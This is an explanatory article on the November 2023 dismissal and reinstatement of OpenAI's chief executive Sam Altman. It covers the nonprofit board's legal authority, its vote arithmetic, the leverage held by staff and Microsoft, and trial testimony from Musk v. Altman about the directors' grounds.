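# The OpenAI crisis of November 2023: the board's authority and Sam Altman's leverage

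## OpenAI's structure, the people and the five days

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Over the next three days investors and executives pressed for his return, Microsoft offered him a job, and nearly all the staff threatened to resign. Late the following Tuesday the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him gave up their seats. The directors gave way to people who had no legal power over the decision, which is a puzzle for anyone who hopes that a board can restrain an AI company.

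### A charity on top of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. A charity cannot raise capital by selling shares in itself, so OpenAI restructured in 2019. By November 2023 it was a group of companies with the charity, OpenAI, Inc., as the nonprofit parent. The nonprofit parent's directors dismissed Altman, and OpenAI (2023), in its announcement of the dismissal, called the nonprofit parent the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities".

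OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company, sat beneath the nonprofit. It paid the staff, sold the products and took investors' money. OpenAI capped how much each investor could earn. For the first round of investors, the cap was 100 times the sum invested, so someone who put in $1 million could receive at most $100 million. Profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit parent controlled the capped-profit company through an intermediate company it owned. A separate holding company, whose owners included employees and investors, held most of the capped-profit company's equity, and Microsoft held a minority stake directly. The whole group was larger. In a court filing two years later, OpenAI (2025) listed ten entities belonging to its start-up investment fund alone. But only the nonprofit parent and the business under its control matter to the question of who could dismiss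 the chief executive.

Shareholders in an ordinary company can usually vote out directors whose decisions they dislike, but OpenAI's investors and staff had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit parent's board, despite their financial interest in the business. Staff held profit participation units, claims on future profits that OpenAI gave them instead of ordinary shares. These units were worth a great deal on paper, and in November 2023 employees were waiting to sell some of them through a tender offer, in which an investor buys from employees and other holders at a set price.

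Microsoft had reportedly committed $10 billion in cash and computing credits, and it ran the data centres on which OpenAI trained and served its models. It had no seat on the board and received little notice of the dismissal, though a company in that position would normally expect a say in the choice of chief executive.

The directors were supposed to protect OpenAI's mission. The company's Charter, published in 2018, commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. The Charter also contains commitments on safety and puts the duty to humanity above the interests of staff and investors.

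OpenAI replaced its 2023 structure in October 2025, when it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new corporation, and Microsoft received 27 per cent.

### The six directors

On the morning of 17 November the board had six members. Three of them worked at OpenAI.

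| Director | Position in November 2023 | Worked at OpenAI | Role on 17 November | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Yes | Lost his job and his seat | Chief executive again, without a seat until March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President; chairman of the board | Yes | Lost the chair and his seat; resigned from the company hours later | Back at the company, without a seat |
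| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Yes | Joined in the dismissal | Off the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | No | Joined in the dismissal | Still on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | No | Joined in the dismissal | Off the board |
| Helen Toner | Strategy director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | No | Joined in the dismissal | Off the board |

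D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the independent directors. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that "the majority of the board is independent" and that the independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. These three were a majority of the four directors who remained after Altman and Brockman had gone, but only half of the six who made up the board that morning. They therefore needed one insider to join them, and Sutskever did.

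The board had also shrunk from nine members to six. Three members had left earlier in 2023: Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist; Shivon Zilis, a technology executive close to Elon Musk; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. The bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove a director, and the four directors who removed Altman would have needed a fifth vote if those three seats had still been filled.

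### The five days

OpenAI's offices are on Pacific time, three hours behind New York and eight behind London. Several of the decisive events happened late in the evening in San Francisco, so newspapers elsewhere dated them to the next day.

| Pacific time | New York time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 November, about noon | Friday, about 3 p.m. | **Dismissal.** The board tells Altman on a video call and then makes the news public. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. |
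| Saturday 18 November | Saturday | **First talks on a return.** The Verge reports that the board is discussing reinstatement. Talks continue on Sunday at OpenAI's headquarters, with Altman present. |
| Sunday 19 November, late evening | Night of Sunday to Monday | **Emmett Shear's appointment.** The board names Shear, former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive in place of Murati. |
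| Sunday 19 November, shortly before midnight | Monday 20 November, about 3 a.m. | **Microsoft's announcement.** Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, says that Altman and Brockman will lead a new AI research team there. |
| Monday 20 November, morning | Monday | **Employee letter.** Staff threaten to resign unless the board does. Signatures eventually reach about 745 out of 770, Sutskever's among them. |
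| Tuesday 21 November, late evening | Wednesday 22 November, early morning | **Settlement.** OpenAI announces an agreement in principle for Altman's return under a new board. |

Microsoft's offer was public before the employee letter, and the staff who signed the letter cited the offer. Many accounts place both on Monday 20 November, which is correct in New York time but hides their order. The order matters to any judgement about what moved the board, because people who threaten to resign with a large employer already waiting for them are in a different position from people who would still have to find somewhere to go.

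The agreement came about four days and ten hours after the video call. Under it, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman of a three-member board with the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an internal investigation into his conduct.

### Authority, leverage and outside options

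Calling the board "powerful" or "powerless" in those days fails to distinguish between kinds of power that were separate at the time. Formal authority is the legal right to make a decision. A restaurant owner has formal authority over the menu, so she can take the fish soup off it even if the cooks disagree.

Leverage is the ability to change a decision by attaching bad consequences to it, regardless of who has the legal right to decide. If the cooks say they will not work on Saturday night unless the owner puts the soup back on the menu, they have leverage over the menu but still no right to decide it. The owner may refuse, but the kitchen will then be closed that night.

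An outside option is what a party gets if it walks away from a negotiation. A cook with a job offer from the restaurant across the street has a better outside option than a cook with rent due and no offer. Leverage depends heavily on outside options, because a threat to leave only works if the employer believes it. The owner's outside option is whatever she can earn with replacement cooks, and the worse she expects that to be, the more effective the threat is.

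The board kept its formal authority throughout and used it twice after the dismissal, first to appoint Shear and then to agree to the settlement. But between Friday and Tuesday, the consequences of standing by the dismissal became more serious.

### What the evidence is worth

The most reliable documents are the short statements the parties published at the time. The board's announcement establishes what the board decided, whom it appointed and the reason it was willing to give publicly. It alleges a lack of candour but gives no example. O'Brien (2023), reporting for the Associated Press the next morning, attributed the dismissal to a review and quoted the board's description of the review's findings.

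Journalists filled the gap within hours, mostly from anonymous sources. Their reporting is good on things that many people could see, such as who entered the building or when a deadline passed. It deserves more suspicion on motives and the state of the talks, because the sources were often parties to the negotiation and stood to gain from a particular story. On the Saturday, for instance, The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return. They did not resign that weekend, and the next day they appointed someone else. Some of the coverage was also a means of applying pressure. The New Yorker later reported that Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive and an ally of Altman's, had passed a journalist negative information about the board during the crisis.

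The law firm WilmerHale conducted the investigation that Altman had accepted. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, including that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This conclusion deserves considerable weight because the lawyers had access to people and documents that no reporter had. But their client was OpenAI, under the board installed by the settlement, and according to The New Yorker they released no written report, so outsiders can't examine the evidence or reasoning behind the conclusion. Altman's conduct may also still have entitled the board to dismiss him, even if it didn't oblige the board to do so.

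Journalists who later wrote books could go back to the same people once the negotiation was over, compare accounts and sometimes obtain documents. But the conversations they reconstruct still depend on someone's memory, and the reader often cannot tell whose.

The best material comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that forced participants to hand over messages and testify under oath. A text message sent on 19 November 2023 shows what its sender was telling someone that day, without hindsight, though it may not have been true. Testimony is weaker evidence because witnesses were recalling events from at least two years earlier, and some had a stake in the result. But unlike unnamed sources in news stories, they testified under their own names and under penalty of perjury, and opposing lawyers could question them. The lawyers chose the exhibits to win an argument about a charity's money, so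 if the exhibits don't mention something about the dismissal, that proves little.

### *Musk v. Altman* and its outcome

Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in February 2018. After an earlier suit in California state court, he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court in August 2024, and the case later expanded to include Microsoft. He accused OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity he had helped fund into a vehicle for private gain. Two claims went to trial: breach of charitable trust (using assets given for a charitable purpose for something else) and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). According to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring.

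The trial in Oakland, California, took three weeks in April and May 2026. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) lists Brockman's personal journal and the board's attempt to fire Altman among the subjects of testimony. On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late.

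The jurors answered no other question. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that the verdict form began with the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, and that jurors who found a claim out of time were to skip the question of whether anyone had done wrong. The jury was only advisory, because a judge decides claims of this type. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with the jurors at once, citing "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026), and adopted their verdict in a written order on 20 May.

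The deadlines were three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Counting back from August 2024 gives August 2021 and August 2022. The case was therefore decided on what Musk knew, or should have known, more than a year before the board dismissed Altman. The court made no finding on whether the dismissal was justified, and a verdict on Musk's two claims would not have required one, because they concerned what OpenAI had done with charitable assets.

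Musk said on the day of the verdict that he would appeal. DW reported that the judge suggested this might be difficult, because whether a claim was filed too late is a question of fact. A party can also normally appeal only once the whole case is over, and antitrust claims by Musk and his company xAI and counterclaims by OpenAI were still pending. On 19 May Musk asked for a separate final judgment on the claims already tried. According to Mondaq's account of the court record up to 10 August 2026, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal.

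Meanwhile, the judge appointed a retired federal judge, R. David Proctor, to try to settle the entire dispute, as NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported in July. As late as 26 November 2026, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* mentioned only Musk's stated intention to appeal. The article also describes the California case as closed, which is correct for the claims tried in May but inconsistent with the record on the remaining claims.

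Two other disputes between the same companies are easy to confuse with this one. One is a trade secrets suit, which Blumberg describes in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*, and in which xAI announced an appeal in July 2026. The other is an antitrust case in Texas, with a jury trial due to start on 15 March 2027. Neither concerns the dismissal. The claims still open in California are also about competition, and in June Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubt that they could succeed in an industry with such "fierce competition". Even a successful appeal by Musk would only reopen the question of what became of the charity's assets, and no pending claim is about whether the four directors had good reason to act.

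## The board's legal power to dismiss the chief executive

The four directors could dismiss Altman without anyone's permission and without proving that he had done anything wrong. The nonprofit parent's bylaws, or internal rules, adopted on 4 January 2016, gave them this power. The bylaws are public because California requires charities to register with its attorney general, and OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) includes a copy.

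### Removing an officer and removing a director

Altman was both chief executive and a director, and the bylaws have a different procedure for ending each role. As chief executive he was an officer, and officers serve "at the pleasure of the Board", which can remove them "with or without cause". An employment contract might entitle a dismissed officer to compensation, but the board can still dismiss them.

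The board can dismiss the chief executive at a meeting or in writing. A meeting requires 48 hours' notice to every director by phone or email. Most of the directors must attend, and a majority of those present decides. A written decision requires no notice, but every director has to sign it. Because Altman was a director, he would have had two days' warning of a meeting, and a written decision would have needed his signature.

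Removing a director works differently, because that power belongs to the corporation's members, who elect directors and can vote them out, much as shareholders do in a business. At OpenAI the members were the directors themselves, each of whom was a member only while on the board. The distinction matters because a majority of members can act in writing without telling the others beforehand.

The four could therefore act first as members, signing a document that removed Altman and Brockman from the board without notifying either man. The four, who all agreed, would then be the whole board and could sign a second document dismissing Altman as chief executive and appointing Murati. Neither step would require a meeting. If they tried to dismiss Altman as chief executive first, without a meeting, they would need his signature.

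The 2016 text left this route open, but it does not show what the four directors signed. Confino (2023), in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*, reported that the directors removed Brockman from the board shortly after dismissing Altman. That may be the order in which the two men heard the news rather than the order of the legal acts.

OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation, and state law follows the same pattern. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, directors can act without a meeting only if all of them consent, while a majority of the people who elect the directors can remove any of them, with or without cause. The section also applies to corporations without shares, with "members" in place of "stockholders". Legislation from the Delaware General Assembly lets a majority of members act in writing without prior notice, but they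 must promptly tell the members who did not sign. Altman and Brockman therefore had a right to be told promptly after their removal, but not beforehand.

Read literally, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and bylaws leave nobody able to remove a director. The certificate, OpenAI's founding document, contains the sentence "The corporation shall not have any members", and in Delaware a certificate overrides any conflicting bylaw. The bylaws let the board remove a director only where the certificate permits it, and the certificate contains no such permission.

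A court would probably try to avoid that result. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) cites guidance from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes summaries of the law. Under that guidance, if a Delaware charity's documents do not address membership, its members are the people who elect the directors, commonly the directors themselves. OpenAI's documents contradict each other, so the rule does not fit exactly, but applying it would make the same six people the members. Neither Altman nor Brockman tested the point in court.

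The 2016 bylaws cap the board at seven, but OpenAI had nine directors in early 2023, so the bylaws had changed by then. The majority rule seems to have survived. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) describes an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as Musk's expert witness in *Musk v. Altman*. On his reading, a simple majority of the nonprofit parent's board could dismiss the chief executive before October 2025. It is less certain that board members could still act in writing without notice in November 2023, although this would explain how the four lawfully acted without telling the chairman of the board.

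### The vote arithmetic

A written decision by the board needs signatures from more than half of all board members, the same number of votes it would need at a meeting they all attended. The number of signatures required therefore fell as members left.

| Stage | Directors | Votes needed | Position of the four who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 9 | 5 | One vote short |
| After one departure | 8 | 5 | One vote short |
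| After two departures | 7 | 4 | Enough |
| Morning of 17 November, with Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd all gone | 6 | 4 | Enough |
| After the removal of Altman and Brockman | 4 | 3 | One vote to spare |

Any two of the three departures would have lowered the threshold to four votes. The last departure mattered more to Altman because it reduced the board from seven members to six, split evenly between directors who worked at OpenAI and independent directors. Neither group could then remove or elect anyone without a vote from the other. On the board of seven, the three directors who worked at OpenAI could have removed an independent director if the seventh member had sided with them.

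The deadlock helps explain why the empty seats were not filled. Willison (2023), a software developer, quoted a comment by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who argued that both sides had been counting votes. If Toner left, Altman would have a temporary majority, which he could use to appoint friendly directors and make the majority permanent. He would have had that majority only if Sutskever voted with him and Brockman, giving them three of the remaining five votes. Toner would also have had to resign, because removing her took four of six votes, and one of the four would have had to come from D'Angelo or McCauley.

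Chairing the board did not protect Brockman from removal. The 2016 bylaws do not mention a chairman. They have the president preside over meetings, let any two directors call a meeting, and give every director one vote. Brockman had to be a director to be chairman, so when four directors voted him off the board, he lost both positions. They let him keep his job as president.

The removals also meant that the independent directors, now three of four, no longer needed Sutskever's vote. By the time he signed the employee letter on Monday, he could not block a decision at a board meeting. He could have held up a written decision by refusing to sign it, but the other three could then have removed him too. Even with Sutskever on his side, Altman needed two of the independent directors to agree to his return.

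### How control reached the business

The business that Altman ran was legally separate from the charity whose directors dismissed him. Aprill and colleagues trace the connection through OpenAI GP LLC, a company that the charity owned outright. It was the general partner of the holding company in which employees and investors had their stakes. In a limited partnership, the general partner manages the business, while the limited partners invest money and stay out of management. OpenAI GP LLC was also the manager of the capped-profit company, with similar powers under that company's operating agreement, its contract with its owners.

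The for-profit entity had no board of its own, according to Bloomberg Law, so the nonprofit parent's directors did not need anyone below them to approve their decisions. The group also included other companies. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which covers the staff's profit participation units, lists one of them, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, as the employer.

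The nonprofit parent had full say over who ran the business, however small its ownership share, because it owned the entity that managed it. Carrier Management (2023) gave the ownership split as 49 per cent for Microsoft, 49 per cent for other investors and employees, and 2 per cent for the nonprofit, citing unnamed sources and a report by Semafor, a news site. Aprill and colleagues could establish from tax filings only that the nonprofit's interest was 50 per cent or less. In an ordinary company, a shareholder with 2 per cent would have almost no say in who ran it.

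Tax law gave OpenAI a reason for this arrangement. A charity that goes into business with private investors can lose its tax exemption if it hands them control. Aprill and colleagues cite a federal appeals court's 2003 decision about St. David's, a hospital charity. The court wrote that judges will presume a partnership mainly serves charitable purposes if the charity keeps control of it.

But the law did not require OpenAI to shut investors out completely. In a tax ruling that the same article describes, a university owned half of a teacher-training company and chose half of its directors. The university kept its tax exemption, partly because it alone approved the curriculum and the instructors. The training company was a small part of the university's work, whereas the capped-profit company was most of OpenAI's, so OpenAI had more reason to be careful.

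Microsoft had no seat or vote on the nonprofit parent's board because it had invested in the capped-profit company. The nonprofit had no shares, and its directors elected one another.

Microsoft could have asked for a contractual right to a board seat, or a say in choosing the chief executive, before it invested. It evidently had no right even to be consulted, because Nadella heard of the dismissal one minute before the public did, according to an Axios report cited by Confino. Karen Brenner, who directs law and business programmes at New York University's business school, told Confino it was unusual for people who supply so much capital to have no "voice or control or oversight".

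### Whom the directors had to serve

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for someone else's benefit. Directors have a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first, and a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Aprill and colleagues explain that a charity's directors owe both duties to the organisation in light of its charitable purposes. The purpose in OpenAI's certificate is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology that "will benefit the public", and the certificate forbids running the corporation for anyone's private gain.

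In the Charter's broader wording, OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". This adds little that anyone could enforce, because humanity cannot sue. An agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) is more exact, stating that the directors owe their duties to the nonprofit parent, its mission and its "public beneficiaries".

These duties rule out some decisions, such as dismissing a chief executive to help a rival firm that a director owns, but they rarely require a particular one. A director who believed that Altman was misleading the board could conclude that the mission required dismissing him, and four days later that it required taking him back because otherwise there would soon be no staff left to pursue it. Aprill and colleagues judge that the directors were acting responsibly and fulfilling their duties if press accounts of their concerns were correct.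 That judgement is about whether the directors were entitled to act, and it would hold even if they had misjudged Altman.

Investors in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary had agreed to put the charitable mission ahead of their own interests. The manager of a Delaware limited liability company normally owes duties to the company and its owners, which might have given Microsoft or a venture capital firm grounds to sue. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the subsidiary's operating agreement changed this default.

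The agreement also contained unusual warnings, which Aprill and colleagues quote. It warned that the company "may never make a profit", that investors might lose their whole investment, and that they would be wise to view it "in the spirit of a donation". It added that it might be hard to know "what role money will play" in a world with artificial general intelligence. Staff accepted similar terms in the April 2023 agreement for their units, which opens with a notice that the mission and the Charter take "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

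### Who could have sued

On Monday 20 November, some investors were taking legal advice about suing the board, according to Reuters' *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (2023). They feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars. Fortune (2023) reported a similar account from two sources of its own, one of whom described a lawsuit as one of several options.

The investors would have had a weak case against the directors. A shareholder who thinks directors have harmed a company can often bring a derivative action, a lawsuit on the company's behalf. In a Delaware charity only the members can do this, and the investors were not members of the nonprofit parent. They could have sued over their own losses, but the directors owed their duties to the charity, and the investors had signed an agreement that put its mission ahead of their profits.

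Even a plaintiff with the right to sue would have struggled on the merits. *OpenAI investors mull suing the board for firing Sam Altman* (2023), Editorji's summary of a Reuters report, notes that a nonprofit board's duties leave it a lot of room for decisions about leadership.

The investors' best claim would have been for breach of contract. Delaware lets the owners of a limited liability company waive fiduciary duties, but not the basic obligation to perform a contract in good faith. An investor might also have had specific promises in a private agreement. Even so, a court would probably have awarded only money, perhaps years later, and would not have reinstated Altman by the end of the week.

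The threat could still worry the directors, because even a weak lawsuit can be expensive to defend. The 2016 bylaws set out a policy of covering directors' legal costs as far as the law permits, but the operative clauses provide only that the corporation "may" do so, so a director who resigned might have had to ask the next board to pay.

Altman and Brockman could have challenged their removal as directors in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes and can decide whether a director's removal was valid. They could have raised the contradiction over membership or argued that the four had used the wrong procedure. But winning on procedure would not have helped for long, since the same four could have removed them again using the correct one. Aprill and colleagues suggest that ousted directors might also be able to sue on the charity's behalf. The 2016 bylaws make this doubtful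 at OpenAI, because a director who loses a board seat immediately stops being a member. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever would have faced the same difficulty after the settlement if they had wanted to challenge the board that replaced them.

The official with the clearest right to intervene was Delaware's attorney general, who oversees the state's charities on the public's behalf and can sue directors who breach their duties. California's attorney general might have acted to protect charitable assets in California, where OpenAI did most of its work, but questions about who sat on the board were for Delaware to decide. An attorney general could in principle have taken either side, arguing that the directors were wrecking a valuable charitable asset or that they were surrendering it to people with a financial interest. But Aprill and colleagues call Delaware "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits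 and doubt that regulators with depleted budgets could do much. Both attorneys general did later negotiate terms for the 2025 restructuring.

### What the directors could not order

The directors could choose who ran OpenAI, but they could not stop its employees from leaving. American employees can generally resign when they like, and California does not enforce contract terms that bar people from joining a competitor. Alliance for Justice, an association of advocacy groups, describes the dismissal as the kind of corrective action a charity's board is supposed to take, but adds that the directors "did not anticipate the effective power of employees threatening to leave". Myers thought the employees had more leverage over the board than the venture capital firms did. The firms had already invested their money, whereas the staff could still stop working.

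The directors also could not supply computing power. Confino called Microsoft's ability to withhold access to its data centres a "trump card". Cutting OpenAI off might have breached Microsoft's contractual obligations, but a lawsuit would have taken far longer than the crisis, and OpenAI needed computing power in the meantime.

Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, and dismissing the chief executive did not cancel it. If the staff moved to Microsoft, they could continue much of the same work there, where the nonprofit parent had no authority. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told Confino that the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter".

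The directors also had no power over future funding. OpenAI would need more capital to train its next models, and although the operating agreement obliged investors to accept losing what they had already put in, they were free to refuse to invest more. Even so, the board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft and then appointed Shear while investors were pressing for Altman's return. Fortune (2023) relayed an argument by the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine that Microsoft's $13 billion had in effect given it control of OpenAI. That argument goes too far as a description of that weekend.

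## How the board prepared and announced the dismissal

Sutskever said under oath, in a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025, that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the board did it. He said he had waited because removal did not seem feasible to him while most of the directors were "obviously friendly with Sam". That changed when Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left the board in 2023.

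Altman had some reason to consider Sutskever an ally that autumn. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish this. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point he supported her leaving. In mid-November, however, he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

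### Sutskever's memo

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever raised serious concerns about Altman, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), The Verge's running notes on the trial. Sutskever then talked to the independent directors. At some point D'Angelo, or perhaps all three of them, asked him for screenshots to support his claims.

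Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent it only to the independent directors, by disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* notes that he also wrote a similar memo about Brockman. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unofficial summary of The New Yorker's 2026 investigation, gives a total of about seventy pages for the "memos", so its figure may include the one on Brockman.

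Most, possibly all, of the screenshots came from Murati. Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports that Sutskever said at the trial in May 2026 that he and Murati had discussed Altman's behaviour "for a long time" before they discussed removing him. He took her information on trust. For example, the memo alleged that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, because of similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, and told Sutskever, who never asked Lightcap about it.

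OpenAI's lawyer went through the memo with Sutskever, asking about one person after another, and Sutskever had not spoken to any of them. The memo suggested people the directors might want to interview, but he did not remember discussing this with the other directors. Asked why he had not approached those people himself, he said that it had not occurred to him. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters, and that second-hand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation".

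These admissions weaken the memo as evidence, but they do not show that anything in it was false. Sutskever knew some of it firsthand. He testified that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

OpenAI's deployment safety board was an internal panel that reviewed new models before release. One of the memo's main allegations was that Altman had misled Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a version of the model behind ChatGPT, had to go through the panel. Murati has since repeated this allegation under oath. Sutskever never checked with Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and he conceded that he did not know whether the panel had reviewed the model.

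Murati testified in her deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department saw no need for a new model to go before the panel (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When the lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Murati is a direct witness to what Altman told her, but the lawyer asked only for her understanding of whether it was true. Kwon's account would have been better evidence of what the legal department had decided.

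### The grounds for the dismissal

The directors' case did not depend on any single episode. In video testimony quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026), Toner said they had used the phrase "a pattern of behavior", which related to Altman's honesty and candour and to "his resistance of board oversight". *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that she also accused him of manipulating the board's processes. Toner said the directors had concerns of their own before Sutskever and Murati materially added to them.

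McCauley described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, in testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, reports her view that the dishonesty had spread through the company. McCauley also explained that candour was especially important at OpenAI because the nonprofit's structure, which was meant to resist pressure from investors, could do so only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. The independent directors did not work at the company, so they could not oversee a product launch unless someone told them about it.

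Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, but she concluded that Altman did not want to help the directors do their job. Zilis, who was then a director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was hardly a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on this point.

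*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises other incidents reported by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later found that the committee had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were surprised to learn that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund. Altman said he did not benefit from it.

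Several of these episodes involve safety reviews, yet Fortune (2023) reported that Toner said in December 2023 that the dismissal was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety. The two are compatible because her complaint was that the directors could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety, and would still have to rely on it when the models became more capable. She was not claiming that OpenAI had built something dangerous that month and that Altman had refused to stop it. Sutskever also connected Altman's conduct to safety at the trial, where he called it "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence.

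Schizer, the law professor who appeared as Musk's expert, thought that conduct like this would justify a dismissal. He testified that a board could not accept a chief executive releasing GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely telling colleagues that it didn't need one, even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was being paid by one side, and he was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove the allegations.

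Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was "completely trustworthy", he replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Gold and Delouya report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that when the lawyer listed the directors' accusations, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of them. Altman called the events of 2023 an "incredible betrayal".

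Four people who worked closely with Altman described much the same behaviour under oath, but they should not count as four independent witnesses. Much of what Sutskever knew came from Murati, and both had influenced Toner and McCauley. Murati now runs a competing company. Sutskever, by contrast, had a financial interest in OpenAI's success. He told the court that he held a stake in the company worth about $7 billion, which a victory for Musk could have made less valuable. There is strong evidence of a serious breakdown of trust, but the evidence on individual episodes varies more in quality. The directors could have improved some of it in November 2023 by making a few telephone calls.

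### The announcement

Field reports that on Thursday 16 November the four directors signed a document ending Altman's employment and naming Murati interim chief executive. This fits the written procedure in the bylaws, as long as the four had already removed Altman as a director.

Altman found out the next day, when he joined a video call from a hotel in Las Vegas, where he was attending the Formula 1 Grand Prix. Sutskever told him that the board had dismissed him and would announce it shortly. Altman asked what he could do to help. This account comes from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as retold in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

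The announcement attributed the decision to "a deliberative review process". The testimony describes the memo and conversations among the four directors and with Murati, but not an inquiry with witness interviews and a chance for Altman to respond. The board said Altman's lack of candour had been "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", thanked him for his "many contributions" and said it expected "a seamless transition".

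OpenAI announced that Brockman would give up the chair but keep his job and report to the new chief executive. He resigned the same day. "Based on today's news, I quit," he wrote to the staff, in a note that Fortune (2023) quoted. The directors had evidently announced this arrangement without making sure that he would accept it.

Axios reported that Nadella had a minute's warning. Most of the staff had none, because the directors had told almost nobody except their lawyers. As a result, no senior manager was ready to defend the board's decision to employees that afternoon. Meanwhile, Altman and Brockman were reportedly phoning employees. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard the two men were telling people, "There's been an evil coup."

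### The silence afterwards

OpenAI did not immediately reply when the Associated Press (2023) asked on the Friday what the alleged lack of candour was about. OpenAI's executives were asking the same question. At one meeting, according to Hagey, Murati and her colleagues gave the directors thirty minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would quit if they did neither.

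In another statement on Sunday, the directors stood by the dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission" and said that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. The statement was a little more explicit than Friday's announcement but still contained no example. Murati told Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently meaning the statement.

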